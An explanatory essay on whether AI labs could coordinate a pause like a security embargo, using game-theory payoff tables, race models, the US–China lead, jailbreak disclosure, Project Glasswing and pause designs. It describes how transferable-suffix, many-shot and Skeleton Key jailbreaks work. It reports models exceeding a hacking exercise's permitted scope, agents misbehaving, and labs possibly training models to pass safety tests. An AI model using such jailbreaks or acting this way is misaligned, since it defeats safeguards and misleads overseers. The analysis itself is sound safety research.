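| Whether a breach shows | Within hours, if a vendor publishes early | Perhaps only when the cheating lab releases a stronger model |
| What ends the agreement | Publication, on the date or after a leak | A judgement that work can safely resume, which the labs may dispute |
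| What non-members can do | Very little, unless they find the flaw themselves | Keep building and catch up |

Most of the trouble for a pause comes from hidden breaches and from labs that never joined.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory can show how much the difference matters. Alder and Birch, two of the router makers from the earlier example, can each wait for the common date or publish early. In each cell below, the first number is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's. The numbers are invented, and for a single round only their ranking matters.

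| | Birch waits | Birch publishes early |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder publishes early** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alder expects Birch to wait, it gets 4 by waiting too and only 3 by publishing. If it expects Birch to publish early, it should also publish, because the flaw will be public anyway. Both companies do best when both wait, and each only has to believe that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

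If two invented AI labs, Elm and Fir, agree to pause, each can keep the agreement or carry on working in secret.

| | Fir pauses | Fir keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Elm keeps working** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here Elm does better by working whatever Fir does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Fir pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if Fir doesn't. Fir faces the same numbers, so both keep working and get 1 each, though both would get 3 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used that name for the labs' position in 2026. Trust alone doesn't solve it, because a lab that is certain its rival will pause has the most to gain from cheating.

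### How soon cheating has to come to light

The dilemma is less severe if the labs deal with each other every month, since a lab that cheats now can lose its rival's cooperation later. Let a lab's monthly payoff be T if it cheats while its rival pauses, R if both pause, and P if both race openly. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives next month's payoff relative to this month's. Suppose the other lab takes k months to notice the cheating, after which both race permanently.

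A lab that keeps to the pause gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total today. A lab that cheats gets T for k months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and that simplifies to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers in the table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5.

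| Months before anyone notices (k) | Smallest d that sustains the pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |

A company that discounted the future only at ordinary interest rates would pass easily, since 10% a year works out to a d of about 0.99 a month. But d also depends on the chance that the AI race will be over by next month. If a lab thinks each month has a 10% chance of settling the race, its d is at most 0.9, and the pause holds with a detection lag of six months but not seven. At 20% a month, it holds with a lag of three months but not four. So the people who most expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough have the most reason to doubt that a pause would hold, though they also tend to be the people who most want one.

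The six-month threshold also depends on the payoffs. It would rise from 0.89 to 0.95 if AI that does its own research made a secret head start worth 9 instead of 5, or fall to 0.79 if joint restraint were worth 4 instead of 3. Joint restraint could be worth that much because racing is expensive. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

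The same formula shows why embargoes hold even when a vendor is tempted to break one. Suppose Alder has its patch ready on day 10 and would get 5 by publishing alone or 4 by waiting. Each period is one embargo, and k is 1 because early publication is visible at once. If Alder would get 1 in each later embargo it is left out of, it will wait as long as it values the next embargo at least a quarter as much as this one.

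The formula makes a pause look easier to sustain than it is, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the labs will punish a cheat by racing, but racing also hurts the punishers and brings back the danger they paused to avoid. A cheat might reasonably bet that they would rather negotiate. Vendors can punish a leaker with much less harm to themselves, by not telling it about the next flaw. Second, the formula assumes that the pause has no fixed end. In a 12-month pause with a six-month detection lag, a lab could cheat throughout the second half and face no punishment before the pause was over. Faster detection, for example through inspections inside the labs, would shorten that period.

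### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

The tables above treat restraint as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus e to the losers, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

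When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3. Losing is worth 0.3 to the second team, because the leader has a 60% chance of success and the second team values that success at 0.5. The second team therefore has no reason to try to overtake, but it would if the leader were any more careful.

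Information and the number of teams also matter. For a μ of 2 and an e of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, ignorance makes the teams safer. None can tell that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, so none has a particular reason to cut corners. This complicates a pause, which requires labs to know more about one another. However, the model covers a single race with no agreement, and the knowledge that makes teams less safe is knowledge of capability. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a lab has stopped training without revealing how good its models are. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.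 They also suggest lowering enmity, for example through joint projects, and merging teams to reduce their number.

### If an unsafe model harms its builder

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives reasons to doubt that a lab gains by cheating on a pause. By Parrack's account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. Axios reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own training.

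Suppose that a lab that keeps working risks an accident that would hurt both labs, and that the expected harm to each is H. Subtract H from both payoffs wherever at least one lab keeps working. With an H of 3, the labs' table becomes:

| | Fir pauses | Fir keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm pauses** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Elm keeps working** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Elm now prefers to pause if Fir pauses, and to work if Fir works. This is an assurance game like the vendors', as it is whenever H is above 2. Elm's choice depends on how likely Fir is to keep its word. If that probability is q, pausing is worth 3q − H(1 − q) to Elm and working is worth 5q + (1 − q) − H. Pausing is at least as good when q is 1/(H − 1) or more. With an H of 3, Elm should pause if it thinks there is at least an even chance that Fir will. With an H of 5 a one-in-four chance is enough, and with an H of 11 one in ten.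 Labs that fear an accident more therefore need less trust in each other to pause, which makes a pause more like an embargo.

Much therefore depends on how large the labs think H is. Amodei wrote in September that the Hugging Face incident had caused minimal economic damage, but worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that harm would fall on other people, and a lab that considers only its own losses will count just the part it expects to suffer.

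Labs may also think that the danger comes from someone else's model. In November Amodei wrote that it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If the leaders of every lab believe this about their own work, each will estimate a low H for its own cheating and a high H for its rivals' cheating. Each then has good reason to want the others to pause but little reason to pause itself. Evidence about accidents at any lab, if all the labs accept it, might do more for a pause than another promise would.

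*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view of David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026, who would make builders pay for the harm they cause. He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs, which should slow down on their own if they think it necessary. The European Union has similar liability rules, which from 9 December 2026 treat standalone software as a product whose maker can owe damages without being at fault. In the game, liability shifts the cost of harm from the public to the lab that caused it. If that lab alone bore the full cost of an accident, and the cost was more than 2, pausing would be its best choice whatever its rival did, and the labs would not need an agreement. Liability works better for ordinary harms than for the ones Amodei fears, because no company can pay out more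 than it has.

### Labs outside the agreement

A lab outside a pause gains a competitive advantage over the participating labs that grows every month the pause lasts, which a vendor doesn't get from being left out of an embargo.

Some of these labs would be Western. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among those who backed Amodei's call in September, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. If a Western company refuses to join, its government could at least compel it.

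A pause that left out Chinese labs would leave out many developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens in China. Several of the Chinese labs also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight models. A pause can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, and companies that never agreed to the pause can build on it.

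Berkowitz reports that Sacks and other prominent technology figures responded to Amodei's essay by arguing that a slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Leavy (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But Amodei had largely conceded the point in the essay, writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If those companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is close to the rule in the race model, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

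In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), so the worse a rival's victory would be, the less caution a given lead allows. The size of e is disputed. Anthropic has argued that the political systems that first build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that the transition is less likely to go well for anyone if authoritarian regimes build it first. This is an argument for a high e. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, and why models should matter so much more than factories, energy or alliances. If Bauschard is right, e is lower and the same lead allows more caution.

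Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. A pause that keeps every lab in place is worth most to the leader. If joint restraint is worth only 2 a month to a lab that is behind, its threshold for d at a six-month detection lag rises from 0.89 to 0.95, so the labs in second and third place are the most likely to cheat.

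### How large the lead is and how much time it buys

Estimates of the American lead differ, partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence compared performance scores and found that the best Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, a Chinese state media outlet, put the gap at about 3%. The same month, Parrack put the lead in research at a few months. The trend may have turned by late November, when Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model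 on the outputs of a better one.

A gap in scores doesn't convert neatly into months, since gaining a few points can take a long time on a hard test and almost no time on an easy one. For a pause, the estimates in months are more useful. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese labs continue at the full American speed. If American labs stopped completely, China would catch up in six months. If they worked at half speed, China would catch up in 12 months, during which American labs would make six months' worth of progress at their current speed. Either way, American labs gain six extra months for safety work, the same as their lead. Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two". Even a nine-month lead is too short for that unless China slows down too.

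Chinese labs might slow down if American labs did, even without an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate the progress Chinese labs make with their own chips, people and data from the progress they get from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in their research. Progress that comes from America would slow when American progress did. If Chinese labs could manage only three-quarters of the current American speed on their own, and American labs dropped to half speed, a six-month lead would last 24 months and provide 12 months of extra time. Nobody has measured that fraction well, but tilmanr and Schaeffer suggest that distillation may be both a significant source of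 Chinese capability and relatively easy to cut off.

Parrack argues that the United States should guard its advantage in computing power, not a lead of a few months. The computing advantage is more durable, and Parrack puts it at about nine to one. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for others. A leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might therefore do research only about 1.9 times as fast. But the lab could also give up most of its compute advantage and still keep pace. Larsen and Dean's reallocation plan, for example, would cut a company's research compute by about 70%, which would still leave the American lab with slightly more research compute than its rival if both began with the same share going to research.

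Deployment is the other half of Parrack's case. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, and China puts half of its unit into research. The United States could match that half and have 8.5 units left for running AI, against China's 0.5, or 17 to one. If three American labs each matched it separately, the ratio would be 15 to one. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including that export controls collapse or that China pools compute across companies when American rivals can't. Pooling seems the more serious worry for a pause, because the nine-to-one ratio is between countries, while the agreement would be between companies that each hold a fraction of the American total.

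Parrack adds that a lead spies can copy overnight isn't worth much, and that a slower pace would give the labs time to secure their models. Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a long, complete stop by American labs while their rivals can keep advancing, and much weaker against a partial slowdown that keeps pace with China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that restraint risks giving ground to authoritarian regimes but argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

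### Whether China would join

An agreement that included China would remove the limit, but Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan within two days, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the two requests together. China would be agreeing to slow down alongside a rival that was trying to hold it back, so its payoff from joint restraint in the game would be low.

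Amodei compares a possible deal to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. This is easier to say for the side that is ahead. Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give that up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. The threat would make refusal worse for China without making second place more attractive. The two governments have made a small start, with White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

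## Joint safety responses that resemble an embargo

The embargo model fits best when several labs have the same safety problem and each can fix it in its own product. The most familiar example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

### One jailbreak, several models

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, even though the companies share no code. Their models learn from much of the same public text, and the companies teach them to refuse in similar ways, so a weakness in that training can affect all of them. Andy Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Using models that anyone can download, they ran an automated search for strings of characters, mostly gibberish, that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then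 tried the strings on commercial chatbots whose internals they couldn't inspect. The strings often worked on ChatGPT, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou's team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing.

AI companies have also warned rivals about vulnerabilities before publishing them. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), from Anthropic, describes an attack that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, then asks a real dangerous question. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer. Anthropic had already shared the details in confidence with researchers at competing companies. Two months later, Microsoft described Skeleton Key, an attack that asks a model to keep its rules but add a warning instead of refusing. It had worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic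 and Cohere, and Microsoft also notified other developers before publishing.

A finder who wanted to warn every affected lab could roughly follow the steps of a software embargo. She would try the prompt on every model she could reach, record how often it worked on each, and send all the affected labs the same report with a publication date. Deploying a fix is usually easier than in software, because labs run most of their models on their own servers and can update them for every user at once. It is harder with open-weight models, because people run their own copies, which the developer can't update.

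A jailbreak fix is usually worse than a software patch. Adding the missing size check to the routers stops that attack completely, while a lab can often only reduce a jailbreak's success rate. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse many-shot prompts, the attack still worked with more invented conversations. Limiting the length of prompts would have stopped it, but would have hurt users who need long ones. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better than the training, and in one test cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

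### A channel for reporting AI flaws

Researchers who find a flaw also need to know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lags far behind software security in this respect and proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and offer a legal safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith, since a company's terms of service may forbid the testing that reveals a flaw. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, much as CERT/CC does for software. The paper gives jailbreaks that transfer between companies as a reason for urgency.

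An evaluator who tests several labs' models can already do some of this work. On 3 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise that began on 25 July. The institute had recorded 19 such events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thus learned that a rival had a similar problem without either lab having to tell the other.

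### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The labs' closest equivalent to a vendors' club like ICASI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all six signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The first is flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the text a model learns from). The second is threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

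According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use the information they receive only for listed safety or security purposes. A member can use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own defences or to generate training data that fixes the weakness. This restriction resembles Openwall's rule that a distributor may use a warning only to prepare a fix.

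By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no counts or specific cases, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchange their worst problems or only the easy ones. The full agreement isn't public either. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out whether or how members would enforce it.

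The Forum's public descriptions don't mention a deadline, a duty to fix anything or a joint release date. Members have a private channel, as in an embargo, and presumably settle the rest case by case. Membership is also narrow. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startup is a member. Since February, the Forum has planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

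Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information about the copying of their models through distillation. Distillation is an ordinary technique when the model's owner allows it, but in adversarial distillation, someone collects a rival's outputs in violation of its terms of service. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safety measures. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect such attempts.

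Sharing helps here for the same reason it helped against Rapid Reset, since a copier blocked by one lab can move to the next, which would benefit from knowing what the first one saw. But no patch ends the problem, so the labs have no date to work towards. According to the subtitle of Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but buying up other people's conversations with a model remains elusive. Just Security was less impressed with the cooperation than Bloomberg, and wrote that companies had not coordinated a response because they feared antitrust law. Both accounts could be right if the labs share warning signs but decide separately how to respond.

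### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could test the models themselves. They published their findings on the same day, 27 August.

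Both labs found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to VentureBeat. On some of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more mistakes. A lab that tests only its own models might never notice that it had chosen one side of this trade-off between declining to answer and making mistakes.

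The exercise took place during a dispute over access. Wired reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. That exception is encouraging because it means the companies could separate safety work from a commercial dispute. But they exchanged only models that were already public, so neither learned what the other had in development, and they risked some embarrassment at most.

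### Project Glasswing: holding back the tool

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic held back a model, rather than the details of a jailbreak, while other people repaired their software. On 7 April 2026 it gave an initial group of about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they could fix important programs before attackers had anything similar. The project expanded in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and in October Anthropic merged it with another programme to form three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

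Within seven weeks Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress had once depended on how fast people could find flaws and now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them. Outsiders can check only part of that total because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without reporting to Anthropic's public ledger. The public figures therefore cover only the flaws Anthropic itself has found in open-source software.

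| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The May figures come from a post on an Openwall mailing list (2026), and the November ones from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Patrick Garrity's critical review for the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted only 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, 15 more than in September, and called this "a staggering failure". According to Cornelißen, the two counts are consistent because the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic, and 217 of them have the status "fixed".

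The higher figure is still only about 12% of the flaws reported, partly because many reports were recent. But even if all 629 fixes had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been open more than five months later, though Anthropic may since have dropped some of them as duplicates.

Human labor is the bottleneck in both reviewing flaws and patching them. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without that review. Some maintainers had already asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a report on longform.social. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received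 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low severity, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

Cornelißen writes that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Private handling takes maintainers' time, and curl now reserves it for the flaws where secrecy matters most. Other projects may well do the same, which would limit embargoes to a small minority of serious flaws.

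Garrity also sees the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people are rediscovering the flaws. He had warned that the longer a finding sat, the more likely someone else was to find and fix the flaw first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the duplicates repeated Anthropic's own findings, so the rise is poor evidence of rediscovery by outsiders.

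Labs could borrow one device from the ledger, which would let them keep a finding secret and later prove that they had known it. For each flaw it plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work back from the code to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the details haven't changed.

No rival lab promised to hold back a comparable model during Glasswing. The partners' head start could therefore last only until someone else released one.

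### The alerts promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. One of its three commitments concerns information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential, and "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI, and warning signs of serious harm. Alerts could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

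The signatories agreed on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but did not commit to creating one. They named no convener, set no time limit for an alert, and did not define a serious incident, though they want to agree on how to classify one. Developers made a firmer promise to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power.

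The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day. A day later, the Dutch government's list added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omitted Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both the Paris group and the Frontier Model Forum, so an alert sent to one group would miss some of the companies in the other.

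The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is ongoing, from incident reporting, which follows a defined event and usually goes to an authority. It warns that companies would tell their rivals less if telling them about a near miss also created a duty to report it to a regulator. The Paris text treats both under one heading, so whoever designs the alerts will have to keep the two separate.

### A dangerous capability that rivals will soon have

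Suppose a lab called Elm discovers on 1 March that its new, unreleased model can, without human guidance, break into the controllers that run pumps at water companies. A second lab, Fir, will probably have an equally capable model in June, and a third, Hazel, in September. The ability is an unintended result of the model's general skill with software, so Elm can't remove it without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

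Private notice carries over well from security embargoes to AI labs. Elm can publish a hash of its findings on the first day, then send Fir and Hazel a test to run on their own models. It can also warn the controller manufacturers, who need to write patches. But Elm's notice reveals more than a notice about a software flaw would. A router company that hears about a missing size check learns only what to fix, while Fir also learns that the ability is achievable and that Elm already has it. The Forum's rules would forbid Fir from using this to catch up, but nobody can check what its researchers do with the idea.

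The three labs could also agree on a common date, say 1 September, before which none will release a model that passes the test. This release hold is less demanding than proposals that would require the work itself to stop. Elm would give up six months of sales, Fir about three and Hazel none. In the router case the fastest company also waited longest, but its customers bore most of the burden. Elm could recover part of its loss by selling early access to the controller makers and other defenders, as in Glasswing, and might not agree to the date otherwise.

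On 1 September, all three labs release their models with safeguards that block requests to attack controllers. The safeguards have to match, because attackers will use whichever model has the weakest ones. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt gets through, assuming attempts are independent.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
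| 99% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If Elm and Fir block 99.9% of attempts and Hazel blocks 99%, an attacker with 100 tries goes to Hazel and has a 63% chance of at least one success. Better safeguards at Elm would not change that. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't quite right because attackers learn from their failures and labs close suspicious accounts. But no plausible correction would make a filter fix the vulnerability as a patch does. The labs would have to keep sharing the jailbreaks that got through long after the common date.

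An early leak would also be harder to handle. When the PHP flaws leaked, the developers could bring their release forward because the patch was nearly ready. If Elm's discovery leaked in April, the labs would have nothing to publish that would protect a water company, and the controller makers might not have finished their patch. Elm's next model might also break into the patched controllers, in which case the three labs would have to start again with a new test and a new date.

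Labs outside the agreement limit how long the hold can protect the water companies. If an open-weight developer releases a model with the same ability in December, users can remove its safeguards. By then, the water companies will have had nine months since Elm's warning to install patches, including six before any lab offered such a model to the public. Without the hold, Elm might have released its model in March, before the controller makers had started work.

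## Designs for a coordinated pause

The release hold among Elm, Fir and Hazel left all three labs free to keep training. To stop or slow training, labs would have to agree on what triggers the pause, who is told, which work stops, who decides, and what ends it. Few published proposals specify all five.

### Five steps, with four ways to enforce them

The most detailed design dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed test at one lab should stop similar work at all of them:

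1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outsider overseeing the work.
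5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would also have to restrict access to any models already on sale that resembled the one that failed. A lab can't do that once it has released a model's weights, so participants would have to give up releasing their frontier models with open weights. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether labs should stop related research or only stop publishing it.

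They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power.

| | Who tests | Who tells the other labs | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The labs, outsiders or both | Nobody in particular, since results are public | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The lab whose model failed | The other labs, through contract penalties | The labs together |
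| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest design to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because nothing ensures that labs comply. They doubt that labs would sign a binding agreement with one another, but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. They think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

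Like CERT/CC, a mutual auditor would pass warnings between competitors that might not warn one another directly. But CERT/CC can't stop a vendor from doing anything, whereas the auditor would decide when several of the world's most valuable companies could resume development. Alaga and Schuett expect labs to hesitate before giving one organisation so much power.

### What Alaga and Schuett leave open

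Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, which models count as similar, or which research counts as related. These are large gaps. In the router case, anyone could check whether Cedar's software contained the faulty component, but no comparable check shows whether Fir's model is similar to Elm's, since the two might differ in size and design and still have the same dangerous ability.

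Labs could also abuse the trigger. A lab in the lead could fake a failure to hold its rivals back, and a lab that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would make the testing transparent and protect whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably take several teams. Labs seem more likely to fake a pass, because a failed test is expensive. They could train their models to pass, or show the auditor one version and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 wasn't the one OpenAI released. Secret tests and hashes of the model's settings would help with both problems.

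A lab can break a contract and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue so that cheating costs more, and asking cloud companies to deny computing power to labs that ignore a pause. They list antitrust law as a serious obstacle, and note that investors might withdraw their money and auditors might leak trade secrets. Repeated false alarms could also teach people to ignore real ones.

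They thought the worry about China was overblown because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their own government. The first two reasons still carry some weight, but the third doesn't, now that dozens of Chinese developers are competing.

Another difficulty is that the developer stops fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrower set of examples) in step 2, yet fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make the model safer in step 4. Alaga and Schuett accept that some safety techniques also make models more capable. They propose limiting the data and computing power that safety work may use. They also propose capping how much more capable the model may become during that work, though nobody has had to write such a cap into a contract between competitors.

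### Asking for the option to pause

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, proposed that the world should have a verifiable option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Anthropic would use this option only if comparable labs did the same. According to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's first essay, the company argued that a lab pausing alone would only "change who the front-runner is". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to find out whether a joint slowdown could work.

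The critics in that article doubted that anyone needed the option. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought AI writing more code showed only that the tools were helpful. Their case has been weaker since November, when the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But the proposal was still mostly a condition for joining a pause, and it left open what would start or end one.

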